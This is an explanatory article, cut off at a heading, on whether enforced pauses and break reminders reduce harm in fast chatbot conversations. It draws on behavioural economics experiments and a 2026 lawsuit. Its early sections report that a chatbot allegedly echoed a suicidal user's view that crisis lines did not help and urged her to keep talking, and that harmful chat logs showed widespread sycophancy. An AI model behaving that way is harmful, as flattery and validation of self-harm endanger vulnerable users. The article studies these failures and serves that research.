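# Do enforced pauses and designed friction prevent harm in fast conversations with AI?

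## What is designed friction, and why is it proposed for AI conversations?

Designed friction is any step or delay deliberately added to a process to make an action slower or harder. Examples include speed bumps, the box that asks whether you really want to delete a file, and laws that make buyers wait some days before collecting a handgun. It is usually meant to reduce the harm people do to themselves or others on impulse. In 2025 and 2026 the idea reached conversations with chatbots, AI programs that reply in fluent text or speech within seconds. Companies added reminders to take a break, researchers built chatbots that make users work or wait for an answer, and at least one bereaved parent asked a court for something stronger.

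That parent is Kristie Carrier, a Canadian who sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026. Her daughter Alice, a web developer, had died by suicide the year before, at 24. According to *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alice first asked ChatGPT about computer faults and a year later was turning to it with suicidal thoughts. Her mother alleges that Alice mentioned such thoughts more than a dozen times, that ChatGPT first pointed her to crisis lines but later echoed Alice's view that they did not help, and that it urged her to keep talking. The complaint also makes allegations about the hours before she died, according to *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death* (Ridder, 2026). OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Alice used is no longer available.

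Carrier is seeking damages and also wants the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. The appeal is that a chatbot answers at once, at any hour, for as long as the user keeps typing, whereas a friend on the phone at night gets tired or frightened and at some point hangs up or calls someone else. But Carrier also objects to what ChatGPT wrote, so a slower chatbot writing the same sentences would address only part of her complaint. In much of the evidence on chatbots, it is similarly hard to tell whether the trouble lies in the speed of the replies or in their content.

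### Terms

Designed friction has no settled name. *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) lists "frictional design", "programmed inefficiencies", "seamful design" and "slow design". *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) uses "microboundaries" for small moments of friction that interrupt automatic use and give people a chance to reflect. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, use "positive friction" for deliberate moves that slow a dialogue to get a better long-term result. "Designed friction" has the advantage of not implying that the friction does any good. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, make a similar point about their own label when they say that friction is a means and nobody should want it for its own sake.

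Latency is the time between a user's input and the start of the system's response, such as the second or so after someone asks a smart speaker for the weather. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) lists low latency among the core principles of usable software, and *Hear You in Silence* (2026) says research in its field has mostly treated delay as a technical flaw to reduce or hide. Latency counts as designed friction only when someone deliberately lengthens it.

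An enforced pause is a period during which the user cannot continue, such as the minute a phone stays locked after several wrong passcodes. An interruption prompt is a message that interrupts an activity but that the user can dismiss at once, such as an email program's question about a forgotten attachment. A break reminder is an interruption prompt that appears after the user has spent a certain amount of time on an activity and suggests stopping for a while. OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*, quotes the message, which ends with "is this a good time for a break?"

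A waiting period is a delay between deciding on something and receiving it, as when a handgun buyer can collect the gun only days later. A withdrawal right lets a buyer cancel within a set period after a purchase, as when a shopper sends back shoes ordered online. People often call both "cooling-off periods", which is unfortunate because inertia has opposite effects in the two. A buyer who loses interest during a waiting period can drop the purchase by not coming back, whereas one who loses interest after delivery has to act to cancel it.

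### Four questions for sorting frictions

Frischmann and Benesch compare frictions on six parameters, including who decides to deploy the friction and what social purpose it serves. The table sorts the terms by four narrower questions that matter more for judging whether a delay prevents harm.

| Friction | Where does the delay fall? | How long is it? | Can the user skip it? | Information, or only time? |
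|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency | Between decision and receipt | Seconds | No | Only time |
| Enforced pause | Before the next decision | Seconds to hours, often minutes | No | Often only time |
| Interruption prompt | Before the decision | Seconds | Yes | Information |
| Break reminder | Before the decision to go on | Seconds, unless the user takes the break | Yes | Information |
| Waiting period | Between decision and receipt | Usually days | No | Mostly time |
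| Withdrawal right | After receipt | Usually days | Yes, by not using it | Mostly time, if the buyer knows of the right |

The timing column is hard to apply to conversation. Deciding and receiving are separate events in a shop, but in a chat each reply completes one exchange and prompts the next. A ten-second delay therefore comes between decision and receipt for the message just sent, and before the decision to send the next one. Which of these matters depends on the user. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an insulting message to a former partner has already decided, so the delay works as a very short waiting period. Someone in the fifth hour of a circular argument decides again at every turn. The withdrawal right has almost no counterpart in conversation, because a user may be able to cancel an order that an assistant placed but cannot undo having read a reply.

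Whether the user can skip a delay depends partly on its purpose. Frischmann and Benesch credit the law professor Mark Lemley with distinguishing friction that serves to prohibit something, like a sobriety checkpoint, from delay that only prompts reflection and leaves considered decisions alone. Most proposals for chatbots aim at reflection. Carrier's automatic ending is closer to a prohibition, though how much it would prohibit depends on whether the user can open a new chat immediately. If they can, the order produces something close to an interruption prompt. Locking the account for an hour as well would make it an enforced pause.

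The last column is the hardest to fill in accurately because most real frictions combine time with information. A warning takes a few seconds to read, and even an empty pause tells the user that somebody thought a pause was appropriate. To separate the two, an experimenter has to hold the time constant. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) does this by comparing an AI tool that unlocks once the user has engaged with the task to one that unlocks after a comparable time regardless. Without that control, the benefit of a pause could be due to the message on the screen. Information without interruption may also do little. Frischmann and Benesch cite security research in which a passive browser warning, such as a change of colour, could fail where a warning that stopped the user and required a choice helped.

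### Impulsive acts and escalating conversations

Friction might prevent two kinds of harm. The first is an impulsive act, such as a bet, a purchase or a message sent in anger, and preventing it means getting the person past the moment when they would act. The second is escalation, in which each turn intensifies the next, as in a quarrel or an exchange where a chatbot returns a user's odd idea in a larger and more certain form. The harm need not come from any single turn. A pause helps only if the conversation is less intense when it resumes, which is not guaranteed. An escalating conversation can also end in a single act, which is what Carrier alleges.

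One hypothesis is that instant conversation makes impulsive harm more likely. People in a hot state (a passing condition such as anger, craving or despair) choose differently than when calm, and present bias leads them to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Shortening the time between wanting to do something and doing it therefore makes people more likely to act before the state passes. A chatbot shortens that time by writing an angry message in seconds, and an assistant with access to a payment card can shorten it further.

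Designed friction is proposed as a way to slow escalation by restoring gaps in the conversation. Ordinary conversation has many unplanned interruptions because people fall asleep, get bored, disagree, or have a bus to catch. A chatbot causes few of these interruptions, so if each reply does push the user a little further, more turns per hour mean faster escalation.

There is some evidence for the escalation half. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), and conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or affection. The paper leaves open whether such messages prolong conversations or whether long conversations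 lead to such messages. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, we cannot use the logs to estimate how often long, fast conversations end well.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to testing cause and effect. They gave 589 conversation histories from 18 such users to a range of AI models and scored each model's next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages to the start of a history, the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These figures are approximate because another AI model did the scoring, with an accuracy of 77.9% against human annotators. The increase is consistent with OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, which had earlier acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in longer ones. In May 2026,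 OpenAI announced updates aimed at risk that emerges over time in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

But these findings are about length, and they do not show that speed matters. The replayed history does not record when messages were sent, so 350 messages from one night give the model the same input as the same 350 messages spread over a month. If a long history weakens the replies, a ten-minute pause does not fix that, because the user returns to the same history. Starting a new conversation might do more. Any benefit of the pause has to come from a change in the user.

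Escalation also varies widely between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, a human rater described one set of conversations with the older GPT-4o as full of escalation. Another rater credited its successor, GPT-5, with calming the user's more delusional impulses, while a third complained that GPT-5 "keeps entertaining the ideas". In *DelusionEval*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no longer its newest model, discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.0%. The rate in the original conversations was 25.0%. Better replies could reduce the problem that pauses are meant to solve, without slowing users down.

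Readily available conversation can also help people in distress. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a single session with a chatbot reduced distress after a breakup more than an assessment alone did, measured seven days later. The session was structured and followed a therapeutic protocol, so the trial provides little evidence about open-ended talk through the night. Still, it is evidence against the crudest version of the hypothesis, that talking to a machine while highly emotional always makes matters worse. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that speed bumps slow ambulances, and a pause that applies to every distressed user will likewise delay some replies that would have helped.

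### What counts as a fair comparison

Direct evidence on whether pauses prevent harm in chatbot conversations is thin, partly because researchers who build friction into chatbots have mostly had other goals. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers on various technologies. Most of the designs require more from the user, restrict access to content, or change the form of the output. Chen and Gero then built six frictions into a chatbot and tested them with 24 people doing short writing tasks, measuring things like workload, memory and the sense of having written the text oneself. They wanted to keep people thinking while they used the chatbot, and they contrast this with apps for curbing screen time, whose whole purpose may be to get the user to stop. They also experimented with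 withholding the reply until a long wait was over, the design closest to a long enforced pause, but dropped it before participants could try it because it seemed out of proportion to a short chat turn and risked feeling punitive.

The case for pauses therefore rests largely on other fields, and whether it is fair to borrow from them depends on three things.

One difference between these measures and a pause in an AI conversation is the mechanism. Frischmann and Benesch cite research that found speed bumps reduce speeds and pedestrian injuries, but speed bumps work largely because hitting one fast is unpleasant, not because they give an angry driver time to calm down. A handgun waiting period delays access to a lethal weapon for days, while a pause in a chat delays words. A forced break in online gambling seems more similar, since it interrupts a fast loop in which each round leads straight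 into the next.

The length of a pause matters just as much. If a person's anger takes half an hour to fade, a ten-second delay leaves nearly all of it in place, whatever the evidence shows about three-day waits. The ten seconds might still work in another way, for instance by giving the person time to reread what they typed, but then the relevant evidence is about rereading.

The remaining condition is the ease of substitution, which means reaching the same harmful end by another route when the usual one is blocked or slowed. A gun buyer avoiding a waiting period may have to find a private seller or cross a state line. A chatbot user who meets a pause can open a rival's chatbot, probably before the pause is over. Other things being equal, an effect measured where switching is hard is better treated as an upper limit for chatbots than as a forecast, at least while each company sets its own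 pauses.

Few studies will match on all three. One that does can suggest how large an effect to expect in a chat. A study that shares only the mechanism is still useful, but it supports the weaker claim that this kind of delay can work somewhere.

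## Why would waiting change what someone does?

A pause could change behaviour in at least five ways, and these call for different pauses. The usual explanation is that people calm down. If anger has to fade, the pause must be long, but if users only need to notice what they are about to do, a second or two may be enough. If a message on the screen changes what they do, the waiting may add nothing. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) notes that governments deliberately alter the timing of decisions, such as through mandatory waiting periods, often with the stated aim of improving those decisions, which is compatible with all five mechanisms.

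### A hot state fades

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, distinguishes ordinary tastes from visceral factors such as hunger, pain, craving and anger. Visceral factors feel good or (usually) bad in themselves, and they also change what a person wants. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and makes aggression more attractive. These states change faster than tastes do. As they strengthen, people focus increasingly on relieving them, on the present and on themselves, until they act against what they regard as their own interest, often knowingly. Loewenstein suspects that high-pressure salespeople warn that someone else will buy the car tomorrow because they want the customer to act before the feeling subsides. A waiting period gives the feeling time to subside before the person acts.

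A simple model shows how long a pause would have to be. Suppose an urge starts at strength x0 and decays exponentially, so that after t minutes its strength is

x(t) = x0·exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the time the urge takes to fall to about 37% of its starting strength. The person acts if they have the chance while the urge is above a threshold θ (theta). Setting x(t) equal to θ and solving for t gives the shortest pause that works, τ·ln(x0/θ).

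If τ is 10 minutes and an urge is twice the threshold, both values invented for illustration, the pause needed is 10·ln 2, or about 7 minutes. An urge of four times the threshold needs about 14 minutes, because each doubling adds another 7. A 10-second pause lowers the urge by only 1.7%, so it stops only people whose urge was already within 2% of the threshold. For 10 seconds to be enough when the urge is twice the threshold, τ would have to be about 14 seconds, which might be realistic for brief irritation but hardly for rage. So if a single pause of a few seconds works, it must work in some other way.

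Research on smoking gives a rough check on the time scale. Shiffman, Shadel and colleagues (2003), in *Efficacy of acute administration of nicotine gum*, had 296 smokers on their third day of quitting light a cigarette, look at it for a minute without smoking it, and put it out. They then chewed nicotine gum or an inactive gum and rated their craving every five minutes for 35 minutes. Craving fell at first in both groups, and nicotine gum reduced it more than the inactive gum only after about 15 minutes. So a provoked urge can start to subside within minutes without the drug, though the inactive gum's strong taste may have distracted the smokers. Sayette, Marchetti and colleagues (2019), in *Pleasant Olfactory Cues Can Reduce Cigarette Craving*, cite a finding that half of smokers who lapse after a craving do so within 11 minutes of its onset, so even a seven-minute pause would end before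 many lapses.

The gum experiment also exposes a weakness in the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the smokers' craving averaged about 35 before they saw the cigarette, and the cigarette added only about 8 points. Little more than half of them reacted to it at all. An urge that decays towards a floor takes longer to drop below the threshold. If the floor is half the threshold, the seven minutes in the example become eleven, and if the floor is above the threshold, no pause is long enough. Someone who has been miserable for months may be in that position. (How long an acute suicidal crisis lasts is a separate question, and an important one for gun waiting periods.)

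What people see while they wait also matters. Loewenstein reviews experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel in which children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. The children found it harder to wait with either treat in front of them. They waited longer when the experimenter told them to ignore the sweets, or to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs. This suggests that chatbot users will cool down more slowly if the last exchange stays on the screen during the pause, although this extrapolates a long way from experiments on children waiting for treats.

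Short delays look more useful if they come at every turn. Suppose that each reply adds a fixed amount, a, to the user's agitation, which then decays with the same τ of 10 minutes. In a long conversation, the level just after each reply settles at a/(1 − exp(−d/τ)), where d is the gap between replies. With a reply every 30 seconds, it settles at 20.5 times a. Adding ten seconds to every gap lowers it by about a quarter, to 15.5 times a. So a delay that has almost no effect once could matter when a chatbot repeats it a hundred times. These numbers are illustrations too, and the result depends on agitation fading between turns, which may not happen if the user spends the extra ten seconds rereading the last message.

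### Present bias loses its grip

Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, begins with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then postpones both options by a week. Even without anger or craving, a present-biased person takes the shorter massage today but picks the longer one for next week, although the extra wait is an hour both times.

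*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models this by giving the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ (delta) is ordinary patience, which shrinks value a little with each further period. The factor β (beta), when below 1, reduces the value of everything that happens later than now. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it imitates a hyperbola's steep early drop with simpler mathematics.

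Suppose sending a cruel message brings an immediate benefit worth 10 and a loss worth 12 the next day, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Sending it now is worth 10 − 0.7·12 = 1.6, so the person sends it. If they decide today whether to send it tomorrow, both the benefit and the loss are in the future, so sending it is worth 0.7·(10 − 12) = −1.4 and they decide not to. But if they have to wait until tomorrow and choose then, the benefit is immediate again, sending it is worth 1.6, and they send it a day later.

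In the present-bias model, a delay between making a decision and receiving the reward weakens the bias, but a delay before the decision does not. Most enforced pauses come before the decision, since everything is as available as before when the chat reopens. Even a delay before receipt has to be long enough that the reward no longer counts as immediate. The model doesn't specify how long that is, but ten seconds is presumably too short.

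Laibson's example of a useful delay is an asset whose owner must start a sale one period before receiving the money. Consumers who foresee their own impatience can use such an asset to protect their savings from it. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may leave people worse off by making their wealth too easy to spend.

Loewenstein doubts that discounting explains impulsiveness in general. It does not explain why a cookie shop can tempt people by venting baking smells into a mall, since the smell doesn't change how soon they could eat a cookie. Loewenstein also cites a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski in which most of the pregnant women planned to give birth without anaesthesia, and most reversed that decision after labour began. None reversed it earlier, although discounting alone would predict some reversals as the date approached. The onset of pain seems to have mattered more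 than how close the birth was.

The two accounts also differ on whether a waiting period works before or after someone places an order. If present bias is the problem, fewer people will order, because the reward is no longer immediate. Those who do order will probably collect, since by then the reward is immediate again. If hot states are the problem, people will still order in the heat of the moment, but some will never collect.

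### An automatic action is interrupted

People do many things without weighing the benefits. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, describe automatic processes that are faster than conscious deliberation and run with little awareness or feeling of effort. Unlocking a phone in a lift is probably an example, and repeatedly typing "go on" to an AI may be another. *Cigarette Cravings, Impulsivity, and the Brain* describes a theory that, as people grow dependent on a drug, their use can become so automatic that it happens without craving.

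Without a craving to wait out, the person needs an obstacle that interrupts them long enough to notice what they are doing. This is where a pause of seconds could most plausibly help. It should work best on people who, once they noticed, would agree that they did not particularly want to continue. It won't stop those who still want to. The obstacle also has to stay noticeable, because if a "continue" button always appears in the same place, pressing it can become part of the routine, which is one form of habituation.

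### The pause delivers information

Someone in a long chat may not know that three hours have passed, and a pause is a chance to tell them. It can also correct a mistaken belief about how long or strong an urge will be. Sayette and colleagues cite evidence that smokers at the peak of a craving overestimate both, and that even unsatisfied cravings tend to fade. A smoker who expects the craving to keep getting worse has a reason to give in now, and a message saying that it will probably pass removes some of that reason.

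Waiting helps here only by getting people to read the sentence. Someone who reads it and believes it could close the window immediately and still benefit. But information can help only people who lack it, and Loewenstein's central cases are people who know perfectly well that they are making a mistake. A furious person probably already knows that they may regret the message tomorrow.

### The hassle makes some people give up

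Some people stop because continuing is a nuisance, even if they haven't calmed down or learned anything. In the example of the cruel message, sending it was worth 1.6, so an immediate nuisance of 2 is enough to prevent it. A warning that convinces the sender that tomorrow's harm is 14 instead of 12 is not enough, because sending the message is still worth 10 − 0.7·14 = 0.2. Present bias makes people discount later harm but feel an immediate nuisance in full, so a clumsy form might work better than a well-written warning.

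However, hassle stops the people who care least about continuing, who are probably not those in most danger. It also stops people from doing useful things. If a delay cuts messages by a fifth, it has not necessarily prevented a fifth of the harm, because the missing messages may have come mainly from mildly bored users.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Real pauses often combine several mechanisms, but the predictions differ enough for experiments to separate them, at least in part.

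| Mechanism | How long must the pause be? | Would a blank screen work? | What happens once the friction is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot state fades | Usually minutes or more | Yes, unless the person broods | The next hot state has its old effect |
| Present bias loses its grip | Long enough to move the reward out of "now" | Yes, if it delays the reward and not just the choice | Impatient choices return |
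| An automatic action is interrupted | Seconds | Yes, until habituation sets in | The habit probably resumes |
| The pause delivers information | Long enough to read it | Mostly no | Some of the effect may last |
| The hassle makes people give up | Long enough to annoy | Yes | Behaviour returns quickly |

Varying the length of a pause is therefore informative. If five seconds work as well as five minutes, fading emotion is an unlikely explanation.

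### How waiting could fail or backfire

An urge may grow while something blocks it. In *Presentation of Smoking-Associated Cues Does Not Elicit Dopamine Release*, a brain-imaging study, 18 smokers reported more craving as the session went on, and more while looking at smoking cues than at neutral ones. Nicotine withdrawal probably caused some of the increase, since craving also rose with the time since the last cigarette. In the decay example, suppose the urge grows by 5% a minute instead of fading. After seven minutes it has risen from twice the threshold to 2.8 times, and the user leaves the pause in a worse state than they entered it. Gambling researchers have measured craving after forced breaks, and gambling is a closer comparison for chatbot use than smoking is.

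An urge that has faded can also return with its trigger. HealthDay's *For Ex-Smokers, Some Cigarette Cravings May Never Leave* describes a study in which general craving subsided as people stayed off cigarettes, while craving in response to smoking cues was stronger after five weeks than after one. *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers* found a similar pattern across groups of users, with cues provoking more craving in those three months into abstinence than in those at six days, but less in those at six months or a year. Both studies concern drug addiction over weeks and months, so they are weak evidence about an evening with a chatbot. But a user who calms down and then reopens the same conversation meets the same trigger again.

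People can also keep anger going by thinking about it. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) draws on the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz's theory that memory links aggressive thoughts to one another and to angry feelings and impulses, so that activating one activates the others. If so, each mental replay of an insult would push the urge back up, and the urge would peak repeatedly instead of decaying exponentially.

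Bushman angered 600 students by giving them harsh feedback on an essay, supposedly from another student. One group then hit a punching bag while thinking about that student, a second hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third sat quietly for two minutes. On a scale from 15 to 75, anger afterwards averaged 29.8 in the first group, 27.3 in the second and 26.3 in the third. The students could also blast their supposed critic with noise, and the first group was more aggressive than the third. The effects were small to moderate. No group sat still while thinking about the critic, as an angry user facing a locked screen might.

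In an earlier experiment that Bushman describes, students read a story about a professor treating a student unfairly and imagined themselves in that situation. Some then wrote about their feelings and themselves for 20 minutes, while others wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. The first group ended up angrier. Twenty minutes would be a long pause for a chatbot, and what the students did during it still made a difference. *Feeling Angry?* (Bushman, 2024) reports that a review of 154 studies found calming activities more likely than venting to reduce aggression. That favours giving people something soothing or absorbing to do during a pause, though some of the benefit would then come from the activity. But a user who is typing furious paragraphs about a former partner may already be brooding, so interrupting the chat could help even if the time itself does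 nothing.

Substitution can also shorten the pause. In the decay model, the effective pause is the shorter of the enforced pause and the time it takes to find another route. If a user can open a rival chatbot and explain the situation in two minutes, a seven-minute lockout delays them by only two minutes. In that time the urge falls by only 18%, from twice the threshold to about 1.6 times, which is still above the threshold.

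A determined person can also come back later. Loewenstein thinks that someone with a grievance who cannot take revenge now would probably decide to take it later, even knowing that the anger will probably pass. People in a hot state plan as if it will last. They may lose interest before they carry out the plan themselves, but a message they schedule while angry will go out even if they have calmed down.

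## What happens in experiments that make people wait before deciding?

Economists often study anger at unfair treatment with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as €10. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1, but most people reject offers that low, giving up €1 to deprive a stranger of €9. Rejection is a small act of revenge, so the game gives some idea of whether waiting restrains people who feel wronged.

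### Ten minutes or a day to get over an insult

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the game with 168 students in Maastricht. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. The other half filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. Acceptance of €1 offers was 0% without the delay and 66% with it, and acceptance of €2 offers was 16% without it and 75% with it. For higher offers the delay made no significant difference.

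That is a huge effect for a ten-minute wait, and it may well be an overestimate, because each condition had only 42 responders and most of the percentages come from the few who received a low offer. The students also spent the wait on one of three questionnaires, which gave them something to do other than think about the offer. Some answered questions about things like their favourite colour, some did puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, and some gave opinions on social justice. Grimm and Mengel found no difference between the questionnaires, but with about 14 responders on each, they could have detected only a very large one. Given Bushman's findings on brooding, ten minutes spent thinking about the offer might have helped less.

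Given how responders behaved, the delay also lowered the offer that earned proposers the most from €5 to €1. Responders' readiness to reject had protected them from low offers, and the delay removed much of that protection, so a pause can work against the person who is made to wait.

Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejections after a delay. They then tested the investment game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows, and the recipient decides how much to return. The delay had no effect in that game. If waiting simply made people more calculating, recipients should have kept more for themselves, so this is some evidence that delay weakens revenge in particular.

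It is less clear that people reject fewer offers after a delay because they feel better. In a follow-up, Neo and colleagues found that delays went with more satisfaction and less disappointment, as one would expect if people were cooling down. But more satisfied responders were more likely to reject the offer, so the rise in satisfaction probably did not cause the drop in rejections.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) tested a much longer delay in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, with 1,250 people playing online. Proposers could offer only an even split or an 8:2 split. Responders answered, then learned that they would be able to change their answer, and 24 hours later received an email with a link for doing so. Some pairs played for cash. Others played for lottery tickets worth an average of one euro each, with six prizes of €500, a cheap way to make the stakes feel high.

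Among the 94 responders who got the 8:2 offer in cash, rejections barely changed after the wait, falling from 42.6% to 39.4%. Among the 112 who got it in lottery tickets, rejections fell from 27.7% to 20.5%. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the lottery version, 11 people switched from rejecting to accepting and 3 switched the other way. In the cash version, 9 switched to accepting and 6 to rejecting. Chance could easily produce the difference between a seven-point and a three-point fall in the rejection rate. Even the lottery result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test (p = 0.029); a two-sided test gives about 0.057.

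The responders' comments are more helpful. One wrote that "The initial rejection resulted from my desire to pay player A back" and added that reason later prevailed. Most of those who softened in the lottery version said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. Yet a day later, people with the unfair offer still reported more anger than people with the even split, by about the same amount in both versions. Some seem to have accepted the offer while still annoyed.

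Fading anger alone would not explain why waiting a day worked less well than waiting ten minutes. One possible reason is that the responders in the 24-hour experiment had already rejected the offer once, and people dislike reversing themselves. A pause before someone writes an angry message may therefore do more than a chance to reconsider one they have already written. This is a guess, though, because the two experiments also differed in setting, range of offers and sample size.

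### Pauses of seconds

Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, tested delays much shorter than ten minutes and closer to what a chatbot user might tolerate. They showed 204 students 64 offers each for splitting £10, and made them wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before responding. One of the 64 decisions, picked at random, determined how much each student was paid.

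Overall, the length of the delay had no significant effect on acceptance. Students tended to reject the worst offers, 90:10, however long they had waited. They were more likely to reject a mildly unfair 60:40 split after a longer wait, so the extra seconds seem to have given them time to find a reason to object. That result is fragile because the statistical test was one-sided (p = 0.0285). Also, someone working through 64 offers in a row is probably not very angry about any of them. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people can get over an insult in fifteen seconds, which fits the decay model's prediction that brief pauses barely reduce an emotion lasting minutes.

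Ferguson and colleagues counted eight earlier studies of time constraints in the ultimatum game. Some found that people accepted offers more often after longer delays, while others found no effect. They suspect that differences in instructions, sample sizes and offers explain part of the disagreement. They also point out that explicitly asking people to reconsider makes them more likely to change their answers. That would have made the 24-hour experiment more likely to find an effect, while people's reluctance to reverse themselves would have made it less likely.

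Shorter waits may help more when the problem is lack of thought. Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) studied how people's choices affecting others changed as they deliberated for a minute. With more time, people cared more about social efficiency, roughly the total benefit to everyone involved. So a minute can be long enough for people to reconsider. But the researchers didn't try to provoke them, and reconsidering how to divide a benefit is presumably easier than forgiving an insult.

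### Waiting to choose versus waiting to receive

In the present-bias model, a delay helps if it comes after the decision but not if it comes before. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) compared the two kinds of delay in *Waiting to Choose*.

The researchers recruited 122 online workers to count the zeros in tables of ones and zeros, a dull job that took about a minute per table. The workers had to divide the job between two one-hour periods, and putting it off usually made it bigger. Forty tables in the first hour became 60, 50 or 45 if left to the second, depending on the version of the choice. In a fourth version, the number stayed at 40. Any time left over was free time, but finishing early did not shorten the session. A patient worker would therefore do most of the tables in the first period.

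Imas and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to four schedules:

| Condition | Learned the options | Made the choice | Began the first work period | Tables put in the first work period, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At the start | 30.4 |
| Wait before choosing | At the start | After an hour | After an hour | 35.4 |
| Choose now, work later | At the start | At the start | After an hour | 31.6 |
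| Wait without information | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 |

Waiting an hour before choosing raised the number of tables people assigned to the first period by 17%, and the share of choices that put all the work there rose from 46% to 73%. Delaying the work itself by an hour had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The present-bias model predicts roughly the reverse.

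The workers in the last row waited the same hour without having seen the options, and they chose much like the workers who had not waited at all. The hour therefore helped only when people knew what they would have to decide, which rules out the simpler explanation that people just got used to waiting or were in a different mood an hour later.

Imas and colleagues call this delay a waiting period, but it comes before the decision, so it is closer to an enforced pause. They explain its effect with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which people act impatiently partly because they cannot picture later consequences clearly. Each time they imagine a consequence, they get a noisy estimate of how good or bad it will be, and they combine these estimates with a vague prior guess. If the prior guess is zero, then after n attempts their forecast averages

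n/(n + k)

of the true value, where k measures how noisy a single attempt is compared with how much they think outcomes vary. (Both are variances.)

The cruel message in the earlier example brings a benefit of 10 now and a loss of 12 tomorrow. With k = 1, a value chosen for illustration, the loss feels like 6 after one attempt to imagine it and 8 after two. It first exceeds 10 at the sixth attempt, and the person then decides not to send the message. In this model, the pause works by giving people a chance to think about tomorrow, so someone who spends it watching videos gets little from it.

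The follow-up experiment doesn't quite fit that last implication. Imas and colleagues repeated the first two conditions with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation but let participants read or watch streamed video. Waiting still raised the number of tables in the first period by 14%. Perhaps people thought about the choice now and then while they watched, or perhaps a few minutes of thought were enough and the rest of the hour made no difference. We can't tell which from this experiment, because everyone who waited did so for an hour.

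The laboratory participants also answered three trick questions that tend to catch people who go with their first answer. Those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, and those who hadn't waited averaged 1.97. Waiting had made people more careful about the decision they knew was coming, but not more careful in general. This is a problem for break reminders, which usually arrive when the user has no particular decision in mind. An hour away from the chat might make someone think harder about whether to send a message they have already drafted, but this result gives little reason to expect better judgement about whatever comes up next.

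### Flour and vegetables

The third experiment in *Waiting to Choose* took place at a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour. It was worth one bag on the first day the customer could use it, and another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Some customers could use it the same day and others had to wait until the next. Among those who could use it the same day, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

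This result is encouraging because the product was real and the wait was short, but the comparison has two problems. People who could use the coupon immediately were already in the shop, so some may have taken one bag to avoid coming back, which everyone else had to do. They may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as a supplement to the other two experiments. The customers who waited were also not consistently more patient. Among those who passed up the single bag, the ones who had been made to wait redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner, often for four bags instead of five.

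Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020), in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, used the same idea with low-income shoppers across the United States. Some groups got 30% off fruit and vegetables, and others chose between that discount and 30% off baked goods. Some shoppers learned about the offer on their phones in the shop, while others had to open the information between 4 and 48 hours before shopping. Both sets of shoppers bought the food at the usual time and ate it whenever they liked, so the wait did not separate buying from eating.

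Across the groups, waiting raised spending on fruit and vegetables by $1.46 a trip, or about 28% of the effect of the discount alone. The comparison that best isolates waiting is among shoppers who had no choice of discount. Their estimated increase was $1.14 (p = 0.34), which could easily be chance. The early message may also have helped people plan a meal or write a shopping list, and it meant they heard about the discount twice, at home and in the shop. A reminder without a required wait might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one.

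### Dropping the people who disobey

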